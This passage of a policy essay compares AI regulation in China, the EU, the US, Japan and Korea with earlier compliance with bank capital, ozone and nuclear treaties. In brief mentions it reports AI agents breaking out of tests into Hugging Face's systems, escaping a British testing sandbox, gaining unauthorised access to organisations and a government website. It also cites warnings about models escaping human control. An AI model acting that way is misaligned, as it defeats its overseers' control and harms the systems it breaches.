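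Choosing the NDRC also has an advantage, because a safety duty it had written itself would start with the economic planners' support, which Korea's first pollution law lacked. The NDRC could then make companies comply by deciding which projects get approval and money. It was already one of the seven bodies that issued the 2023 measures on generative AI, so the announcement is less of a takeover than it may look. An AI law's effect on safety will depend largely on whether the life-cycle standards are mandatory and whether they apply to models before release, and Wang's promise, as Caixin reports it, leaves both questions open.

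### Zhang's case for deliberate leniency

The best-known explanation for this pattern is in the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Zhang argues that the Chinese government is deliberately lenient towards the AI industry, although foreigners usually think of its regulation as strict, and that its rules do little to protect the public. She thinks the rules are mainly meant to signal that the state supports AI and to coordinate the companies, investors and local governments that build it. She expects this approach to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but sees a risk that regulation will fall behind and lead to accidents or even disasters.

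The history of the 2023 measures supports her. An April draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned material. The final version, published in July, called only for effective steps to improve accuracy, dropped the deadline and exempted work not offered to the public. Cheng and Lim add that AI companies help shape the rules that apply to them.

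Zhang's argument is less convincing on content. Thorbecke calls China's AI rules "burdensome", and developers who have to assemble thousands of test questions would probably agree. Zhang also wrote before the 2026 campaign and the higher fines. How strictly the government treats a harm depends more on the state's interests than on the size of the danger. Discrimination is among the 31 risks, but the chatbot tests give a rejected job applicant little help because they examine what a model writes, not how an employer uses it.

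If the leniency is deliberate, officials may think the extreme dangers are exaggerated, or they may take them seriously but judge that falling behind the United States would be worse. It matters which view prevails, because officials who hold the second would be far easier to persuade to tighten the rules.

### A warning in the Party's journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance signed Qing Yuan. The author wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026),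 in *Trump on superintelligence*.

That post also cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. The essay's recommendations support the second point. The author wants red lines and human control of AI, but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment and full use of AI in the real economy. Much of the rest criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, which makes the warning useful to Chinese diplomats as well.

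Still, the essay is probably more than diplomacy meant to impress foreigners, because *Qiushi* is written for Party officials. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished the section on dangers, leaving out the recommendations but linking to the full text. The essay also follows Xi Jinping's lead. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in July he told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

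Chinese scientists had warned of the danger earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a warning that AI could in the long term replace humankind and cause its extinction. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned of this danger, was looking for encouraging quotations, so its collection shows that such views exist in China but not that they are common. There are plenty of other views in China. Beijing has called some American warnings fearmongering. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is a step towards the kind of explosion that *Qiushi* warned about.

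Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a different reason for calm. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to experience them. This applies the logic of catch-up growth to safety, with the leader meeting the dangers first and the follower learning from its accidents. The argument would be good if the follower were many years behind. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and by August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got around the controls of a British testing sandbox. The two incidents differ greatly in seriousness, but a month is too short to learn from the first and write rules before the second.

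### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot's next step is the best evidence that some Chinese developers act on these concerns. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. For a company that publishes its models, removing data is a more serious measure than adding a filter, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter but would need data and further training to restore the missing knowledge.

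The previous model had scored only 33 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points) and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. The new model's parameters have been public since 4 November. No specific legal duty seems to have required Moonshot's decision, and the company may have wanted to reassure foreign customers after the sandbox incident. The decision fits the view that concern is real, and also indicates how much a competitive company will voluntarily give up for safety.

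Beijing is most likely to go beyond voluntary measures on cyberattacks, because they threaten the state itself. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for much stronger AI security. In July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Such limits might keep dangerous abilities from attackers abroad, or just keep valuable technology from competitors, but they would not affect how a model behaves inside China.

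### What the CAC could test

The Chinese government has the capacity to regulate AI companies. It can review over 1,200 services, make platforms check uploads for hidden marks, and remove thousands of products in three months. Where it leaves companies alone, the reason must be that it has other priorities or that the danger is too hard to measure.

One obstacle is that catastrophic failures may be too rare to measure easily. The CAC's tests work because bad answers are common enough to count. With 1,000 questions the margin of error is about two percentage points, so officials can easily tell a chatbot that gives 95 per cent acceptable answers from one that gives 85. But if an AI agent did something catastrophic in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it about nine times out of ten (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, testers would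 need about 30,000 tasks. They would also have to make the tasks realistic and stop the agent from getting around the test, which Kimi K3 managed to do. The *Qiushi* essay concedes that traditional assessment methods can hardly predict what advanced agents can do.

This explains why China has no pass mark for loss of control, but not why it lacks simpler duties. Hacking ability, for example, can be measured precisely enough for Moonshot to report it to half a percentage point. The CAC could require every developer to submit such scores, and to disclose how much computing power it used and which outside experts tested the model, without first deciding what result is too dangerous. The 2024 document on chatbot tests already told developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, although it set exact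 percentages for forbidden questions.

The gap is therefore due more to priorities than to difficulty. Without waiting for the AI law, the CAC could begin to close it by adding a page on dangerous capabilities to the filing in which companies already submit their lists of blocked keywords, and refusing a filing number to any company that left the page blank. This would not cover models that are never released to the public. Covering those would require changing the 2023 exemption or passing a new statute.

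## Whether the United States, the European Union and Japan behave differently

Korea, Taiwan and China have each avoided placing costly safety duties on the AI developers they want to succeed, or delayed enforcing them. Perhaps every government now puts AI growth first, in which case this is weak evidence about developmental states. In 2026 the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act, and the American government called its framework for frontier models voluntary. Japan, the country for which Johnson coined the term "developmental state", has an AI law without penalties.

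### Europe delays one set of duties and enforces another

The EU's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance harder than expected.

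Korea's science ministry could have given similar reasons for its grace period, but the two delays have different legal effects. A European bank that uses an unchecked loan model has no duty under these provisions yet, while a Korean firm may already be breaking a law that nobody enforces. The EU also tightened one rule. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* that from 2 December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Korea's AI Basic Act requires only a label on such images.

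The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Europe had a grace period too, because the European Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year and instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. That period ended on schedule in August 2026. Three weeks later, on 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

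More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that some of the most advanced developers also had to say how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, and how much access they give outside evaluators. A company that ignores two requests risks a fine. The AI Office can also test models itself and order changes. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

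The AI Office's hardest test so far concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that some lawyers think the act's research exemption puts testing beyond the office's reach. If they are right, European law has a gap like the one in China's chatbot rules, which do not cover unreleased models.

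In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that urges the EU to use fines and removal from the market if necessary. Its signatories want officials to check what developers report about their own models, since the strictest duties depend on those reports. As of early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer or ordered changes to a model.

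Staffing may limit how much the EU can check. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request. That is a far better ratio than Taiwan's pollution inspectors had, but testing a frontier model takes far more work than sampling a factory's waste water. Rules that member states enforce are further behind. National enforcement can begin only when a country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report 2026).

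### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a "voluntary framework" under which developers let the government review their models. Just Security points out that the order cites no law that would support mandatory permits, and expects courts to block any attempt to require permits without such a law.

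Yet on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the company then disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which were foreign nationals. Anthropic restored access at the start of July. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

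Korea, Taiwan and Japan do not appear to have done anything so drastic to a leading domestic developer. Later in June, under government pressure, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to users whom officials had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The American government was therefore willing to give up some growth when it saw a threat to security. In Park Chung-hee's Korea, by contrast, security was a reason to build factories faster.

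However, the intervention was a poor model for safety regulation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "entirely arbitrary", because officials had set no threshold for danger and acted only after the release. They reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, but outsiders cannot check what it requires. The framework leaves out open models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

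State laws are easier to interpret. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. New York's law takes effect in 2027 and will require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, and companies have already begun to register, ZDNet Korea reports.

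Congress has passed nothing comparable. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three newer proposals would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of them would override stronger state laws. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

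### Japan asks without ordering

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets national aims and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, but places no duties on developers. Haggard and McKinney, two former American diplomats, explain in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (2026) that ministries supply the details through guidance they cannot enforce. The government also plans to expand its AI Safety Institute, which already evaluates frontier models.

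Guidance without penalties has a long history in Japan. MITI often told firms what it wanted without issuing a formal order, and they had reason to comply because it controlled their access to foreign exchange. Its successor has no such leverage over AI developers, least of all American ones. Japanese firms may still follow official guidance to protect their reputation or their access to public contracts, but public counts of fines or orders would not show whether they do.

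*Balancing Risk and Innovation*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, an American technology industry site, praises Japan for relying on existing laws and criticises Korea for its compute threshold, local representatives and on-site inspections. Foreign companies evidently expected Korea's law to cost them more than Japan's. Japan and Korea are both rich democracies with similar histories of industrial policy, so that history cannot explain why their laws are so different.

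### The cases side by side

The table covers rules written for AI, as of early December 2026. "None known" means that no action appears to be public.

| | Duties on companies in force | Maximum penalty | Independent regulator? | Enforcement | Can courts or citizens force action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose models, transparency, bans | €15 million or 3% of turnover for general-purpose models | No, the AI Office is part of the Commission | Formal requests for information, no fines known | People can complain; power to compel the office unclear |
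| United States | State laws, no federal statute | $1 million per violation in California | Not federally; state attorneys general act separately | Two models withdrawn; state penalties unknown | Yes, through private and state lawsuits |
| Japan | None | None | No regulator | None | Only under other laws |
| Korea | Notice, labels, high-impact and frontier AI | About $20,000 | No, a ministry | None known | Under other laws; power to compel the ministry unknown |
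| Taiwan | None | None | No, a council and ministries | None | Victims can sue under older laws |
| China | Registration, tests, labels, content | 10 million yuan | No | Over 14,000 websites, apps and other products dealt with | Little sign of it |
| Vietnam | Classification, labels, incident reports | Unknown | No, a ministry | Unknown | Unknown |
| India | Labelling under an older law | Unknown for labelling | No, a ministry | Unknown | Yes, but courts are slow |

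Much of the objection is right. None of the eight has an independent national regulator for AI, and rich governments outside East Asia also postpone expensive duties. But the four developmental states in the table, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and China, also differ from one another. Chinese officials take products off the market, while Japan's law has no provisions for officials to enforce.

### Why eight cases cannot settle it

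One pattern does seem to set the developmental states apart. Only the EU and the United States have publicly used legal powers against developers over the dangers of frontier models, and neither is a developmental state. If the two governments that acted were a random pair from the eight, this pattern would occur 21 per cent of the time, because six of the 28 possible pairs contain no developmental state.

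The location of frontier companies could also explain the pattern. Most developers of the strongest general-purpose models outside China are American, so the European rules that went ahead apply mostly to foreign companies, while many of the postponed duties would have applied to European banks, employers and manufacturers. A government that cared only about its own growth might have made the same choice. However, the European developer Mistral also has to follow the model rules, and foreign firms benefit from the delay too. Income is a less promising explanation, because Japan, Korea and Taiwan are also rich.

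Australia fits this explanation too. It has no leading frontier developer to protect, and an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites. ZDNet Korea reports that Australia plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports, and to create a dedicated regulator. But this is still a plan, and the break-in may have influenced it more than the lack of a domestic developer did.

The effect of competition with rivals is hard to separate from the effect of where frontier companies are located. American officials worry about losing their lead to China, and Korean officials worry about never catching up. Either fear could justify weak rules, and both countries act on these fears and treat AI as a matter of national security.

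The EU's act is also older than Korea's. It entered into force in August 2024, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests almost 25 months later. Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024, and the minimum grace period ends after about the same interval, in January 2027. If the science ministry starts asking companies for evidence then, timing will explain much of the apparent difference between Korea and Europe.

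A better test would compare how governments respond to the same serious incident, instead of comparing laws of different ages. The leading models have users in many countries, so researchers could choose one incident and record whether each government demanded information, ordered changes or did nothing within six months. They would still need to account for where the victims lived and where the developer was based.

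Comparing companies within a country would rule out more of the rival explanations. We would expect a developmental state to go easier on the firms it has chosen to support. A government that only wanted growth would have less reason to treat a subsidised developer better than an equally productive firm without subsidies. In Korea, researchers could check whether the ministry investigates members of the national model programme less often than other firms after similar complaints. National income, the law and the regulator would be the same for both groups.

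Such a study would need about 40 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between investigation rates of 20 and 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The national programme began with five teams, so researchers would have to include suppliers and other subsidised firms. They would also have to wait for Korea to start routine investigations.

### The differences that remain

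Having one ministry both promote and regulate AI is not unique to developmental states. The EU's AI Office reports on both its innovation work and its enforcement, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists innovation and adoption as part of the work of the office's new scientific adviser. All three bills in the US Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business.

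A larger difference is who can act when the main agency does not. California can regulate developers while the federal government hesitates, and its attorney general does not answer to the president. Korea's privacy commission plays part of this role, but only where personal data is involved. Japan and Taiwan have regulators for particular sectors, but not for general models.

Fines differ even more. For an AI developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is €600 million, more than 30,000 times Korea's. If a safety team costs €30 million a year, avoiding the EU fine justifies that cost once the yearly chance of paying the maximum exceeds 5 per cent. But the EU has not yet imposed such a fine, and companies may doubt that it will.

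Private lawsuits are probably the clearest difference between the United States and the other cases. In 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI in California over his suicide, without waiting for any AI regulator to act. The same year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books. That case concerned copyright, but it shows that a private claim can cost a developer far more than most of the penalties in the table. American companies therefore have a reason to prevent some harms even where Congress has passed no safety law.

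This pressure is weakest for the most extreme dangers. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the disaster killed enough people, there might also be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

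## How growth-first states have kept earlier international agreements

Governments can make agreements with one another where lawsuits and national fines are not enough. The promises made at AI summits are too recent to judge, but East Asian governments have decades of experience with agreements that required them to give up something useful. They kept some of these agreements and only pretended to keep others.

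### Mock compliance in banking

Officials in rich countries blamed the 1997 Asian financial crisis on weak supervision of banks and companies. International bodies then drew up standards for banking, accounting and corporate governance, and most governments in the region promised to adopt them. The standards were voluntary, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made some of the reforms a condition of its rescue loans.

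The best-known banking standard was older. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main rich countries, agreed that an international bank should have

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8 per cent

Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The risk weights make a bank hold more capital against a company loan than against a mortgage. Suppose a bank has lent 100 billion won to companies and has 10 billion won of capital, a ratio of 10 per cent. If its borrowers will never repay 5 billion won, writing off that amount cuts the ratio to 5/95, or 5.3 per cent, and the bank must find new capital or lend less. If the regulator lets the bank treat the bad loans as sound, the ratio stays at 10 per cent.

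This is mock compliance, Andrew Walter's term for formally adopting an international standard while behaving differently. Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, explains why governments choose it. Strict banking rules impose costs at once on banks and the companies that borrow from them, while the benefit, a more stable economy, comes later and goes to everyone. Foreign investors can read a new law but can't easily inspect thousands of loans. A government can therefore satisfy investors by adopting the standard and satisfy its banks by not enforcing it. Walter does not put this as a formula, but the choice resembles that of a power plant deciding whether to run its pollution filter. Pretending pays when

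c > p × L

Here c is the cost of real compliance, p is the chance that outsiders discover the pretence, and L is what the country loses if they do. Walter predicts that compliance will be cosmetic where real compliance is expensive for firms and hard for outsiders to observe.

Walter identifies four points at which compliance can fail. The legislature may refuse to pass the rule, the government may choose not to enforce it, the agency in charge may be unable or unwilling to apply it, or firms may disobey it. A government that chooses not to enforce a rule has good reason to blame its agency or its firms instead, and Walter admits that outsiders often cannot tell the difference.

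He tested the theory by comparing two standards. The IMF's data standard requires governments to publish economic statistics, which costs firms little, and anyone can look up whether a country has met it. International accounting rules cost firms much more, and even experts struggle to judge how closely a country follows them. By the end of 2003, eight of the ten main East Asian economies had met the data standard and none had fully adopted the accounting rules. The comparison only partly supports the theory. It can't show whether cost or difficulty of checking mattered more, because the accounting rules were both costlier and harder to check, and a government that declines to adopt a standard isn't pretending to follow it.

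Bank capital is a better test because nearly every country claimed to meet the 8 per cent minimum. Walter compared the official ratios with ratings from Moody's, a credit rating agency, of how financially strong banks would be without government help. The ratings run from A (strongest) to E.

| | Official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
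| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D− |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| Korea | 10.8% | D− |
| Japan | 10.5% | D− |

Indonesian banks reported much higher capital ratios than American ones, yet Moody's gave them the lowest rating. Moody's also considered other factors, so the low rating alone does not prove that the ratios were false. The evidence from Thailand is more direct. Singapore's regulator made the bank DBS disclose its Thai subsidiary's finances under Singapore's rules. By those rules, the subsidiary had about five times as many bad loans and was technically insolvent, though under Thai rules its assets exceeded its debts.

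Walter later extended the argument in a book, *Governing finance* (2008). He studied banking supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, and both in Malaysia and Korea, where he also looked at financial disclosure. He found mock compliance in all four countries, to varying degrees. The crisis had left many banks and companies too weak to meet the new standards. Families also controlled many of the firms, and rules that protect outside shareholders or limit lending to related companies would have reduced the families' power.

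Singapore and Hong Kong complied much more fully and set their minimum higher, at 12 per cent. Walter argues that complying was easier for them because the crisis had hurt them less. Wealth alone does not explain the difference, since Japan was rich but only pretended to comply. Nor does having an independent regulator, since Singapore had none. A severe crisis increases the foreign pressure to adopt a standard, but it also makes the standard harder to obey.

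The IMF was a poor watchdog because reporting the truth could have caused a crisis, which gave it a strong reason to keep quiet. If it had announced that Thai or Indonesian banks needed more capital, depositors might have rushed to withdraw their money, and the governments would have had to find funds they did not have.

### When bank rules became real

Hyoung-kyu Chey's *Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (2006) examined compliance with the Basel rules in three developmental states, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, from 1988 to 2003. It found that all three complied formally for most of the period, but that compliance was "cosmetic" throughout in Japan and for long periods in Korea and Taiwan. Chey's "cosmetic" means much the same as Walter's "mock".

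Japan had helped to write the Basel Accord's rules on bank capital. Its negotiators won the right to count 45 per cent of unrealised gains on shares as capital, which made Japanese banks look better capitalised until the stock market crashed in 1990. Chey (2013) disputes the common view that Japan was the Accord's main victim. Regulators later let banks also count expected tax savings from past losses, which have value only if a bank makes profits again. By 2003 these savings made up more than half of the core capital of Japan's major banks, and all of it at two of the top seven. Walter reports an estimate that the stricter American limit on counting them would probably have forced Japan to recapitalise, nationalise or close most of its important banks. Honest compliance would have been very expensive, which helps explain why officials avoided it.

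Taiwan's regulator adopted the rules because it wanted sounder banks, and it enforced the rules in the early 1990s. From the mid-1990s, domestic politics weakened the state's ability to deal with failing banks, and compliance became cosmetic.

Korea moved in the opposite direction after the crisis. In June 1998 the government closed five banks that had failed the capital test and put public money into others. Chey judges that Korea complied to a high degree in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Walter is more critical, though he thinks Korea faked compliance less than Thailand or Indonesia did. He points out that the authorities let banks rebuild profits by rapidly expanding credit card lending, which produced a new wave of bad loans. Both accounts can be true if Korea strengthened its banks but still let them take too much risk.

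Foreign pressure cannot fully explain the Korean improvement, because the IMF also lent to Thailand and Indonesia. Chey finds that pressure from other governments and from markets produced little more than formal compliance. Real compliance also needed domestic enforcement, which depended on whether the state could handle banks that failed the test, who would bear the cost, and how independent the regulator was. His *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?* (2007) also challenges the idea that market forces led Korea and Taiwan to adopt the Basel rules at all.

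Pretending to comply may sometimes be harmless. Pagliari (2014), in *Fixing International Finance*, a review of Chey's later book, suggests that it can correct a standard that rich countries designed and that suits other economies badly. This defence is reasonable for a rule about accounting categories, but weaker when other countries rely on the promise for their own safety, as they did in agreements on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons.

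### How the ozone treaty won over late developers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which factories used in refrigerators and insulating foam and to clean electronic parts. Several Asian countries were catching up through these industries, so a ban threatened their growth more directly than a rule about bank accounts did.

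The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time. Rich countries had to end nearly all production and use of CFCs by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could wait until 1999 before freezing their use. They then had to halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. From 1991, rich countries also paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production in stages.

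The Montreal Protocol required members to stop trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, and later to ban imports from those countries of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Korea had worried in 1972 that environmental rules would hurt its exports, but staying out of the protocol would now have put those exports at risk. It joined in 1992. Taiwan, which was outside the United Nations, could not join but followed the rich countries' timetable anyway.

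Governments report their own production and use of CFCs, which would normally make cheating easy. But CFCs stay in the air for decades and spread around the world, so scientists can check the reports against measurements of the atmosphere.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

In May 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2013, although no country was supposed to be producing it. Measurements from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, helped them trace the source.

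Air that had crossed eastern China reached these stations with more CFC-11 in it than clean air from the ocean. Scientists used weather records to work out which places each sample of air had passed over, and then looked for the pattern of emissions that best explained the readings:

y = Hx + e

The list y contains the amount by which each measurement exceeds the clean background, and x contains the unknown emissions from each area. H gives how much a tonne released in each area raises each reading, and e is the error. Researchers ran four versions of the calculation so that the answer would not depend on one model of the weather.

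Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. An environmental group and journalists had also found evidence that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. The Chinese authorities identified and closed some illegal plants.

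Emissions then fell quickly. Eastern China released roughly 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 but only 5,000 in 2019. That was below the 2008–2012 level of about 7,200 tonnes a year, which had come mostly from old foam and equipment. According to the later research, the world had probably avoided any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

Public exposure may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of two gases linked to CFC-11 production fell one to two years earlier, which suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline may have come before the public reports. China was running large inspection campaigns against industrial pollution at the time, and these could have closed some of the factories producing CFC-11.

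Most of the known evidence points to illegal producers rather than a decision by the central government to break the treaty. In Walter's terms, firms disobeyed and local agencies either failed to notice or did not act. Local officials had little reason to look, because CFC-11 does not visibly pollute the air in their own city and controlling it probably didn't count towards their promotion. The treaty may also have unintentionally made CFC-11 more tempting to use. In 2013, the year the extra emissions began, developing countries had to start limiting HCFCs, the family of chemicals that included the usual replacement for CFC-11 in foam.

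Atmospheric monitoring also has limits. It took about five years to expose the cheating, partly because foam traps the gas and releases it slowly. By 2019 the foam and equipment in eastern China may have held 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, over twenty times what the region released that year. Closing a factory does not remove the foam already in buildings. The Conversation (2019) adds that a similar factory might have escaped notice in a region without measuring stations downwind. The sources of the rest of the global increase remain uncertain.

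### South Korea's bomb

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear power. Park Chung-hee wanted nuclear power for Korean industry, but he also wanted a bomb because he doubted that the United States would keep defending the country. The United States had decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from Korea.

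Park authorised a secret weapons programme in late 1974. Korea also negotiated to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one used on Nagasaki (Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). Korean officials said the plant was only for study.

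South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, largely because Canada wanted it to do so before selling it a reactor. The weapons programme continued for another 20 months, so ratification was at first another case of mock compliance. Unlike bank regulators, President Park could not hide the purchase the programme depended on from outsiders, because France and Canada were both talking to Washington.

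The Americans used the Korean government's plans for growth as leverage. Lodal and Elliott, in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, set out a plan to tell Seoul that the reprocessing plant could jeopardise an American loan for Kori-2, a power reactor. In November 1975, after Korea had twice refused to cancel the plant, the State Department officials Habib and Lord recommended in *Korean Reprocessing* that Korea be warned it would lose $249 million in credits for the reactor, roughly 1 per cent of Korea's yearly output. They also proposed offering more help with nuclear technology that could not easily be used for weapons. They suspected that the Korean refusals were partly a bluff.

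Korean negotiators complained, fairly, that Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France without American objections and had not yet ratified the treaty. The Americans answered that a plutonium plant near the North Korean border was far more dangerous. They also made cancellation easier by getting France to agree not to object if Korea compensated the supplier.

Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976. According to the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow". *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) uses Korean documents to date the end of the whole plan to early 1976. However, *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) finds that Park did not suspend the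 weapons programme until December, and that some related work, notably on missiles, continued afterwards.

Hayes and Moon think Park gave up his nuclear weapons programme mainly because the United States showed in 1975 and 1976 that it would still defend South Korea. After North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in August 1976, for example, the United States sent warships and flew bombers near the North. The Americans had also threatened to end their support for South Korean nuclear power. And the programme's team of about fifty warhead designers had made little progress, so Park was giving up less than he had hoped to have.

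By June 1978 the CIA could find no evidence that Korea was designing a bomb, enriching uranium or trying to acquire reprocessing capability. Korean researchers had turned to making fuel for power reactors. Korea later built one of the world's largest nuclear power industries and exported reactors. Its compliance was imperfect. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had carried out small undeclared experiments involving plutonium in 1982 and uranium enrichment in 2000.

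### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan had similar motives and depended even more on the United States, yet it took much longer to stop. The main episodes in Burr (2007), *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, show how often Taiwan's government gave the same assurance.

| | What outsiders found | What Taiwan did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French firms about a reprocessing plant | Said it had dropped the idea |
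| 1976 | New efforts to obtain reprocessing technology | Promised to end all such activities |
| 1977 | Contact with a Dutch firm and an unmonitored exit from a reactor's fuel pond | Closed a laboratory and suspended the reactor |
| 1978 | Signs of secret work on enriching uranium | Denied any intention to build a bomb |
| 1988 | A new facility for handling plutonium | Agreed to dismantle it and shut the reactor |

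International inspectors found part of the evidence of Taiwan's nuclear activities in the 1970s. The Institute for Science and International Security credits the IAEA with a vital role in uncovering them, although Taiwan volunteered little information. The IAEA installed extra cameras and checked used fuel, and American experts made their own visits. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that few other countries would tolerate such treatment.

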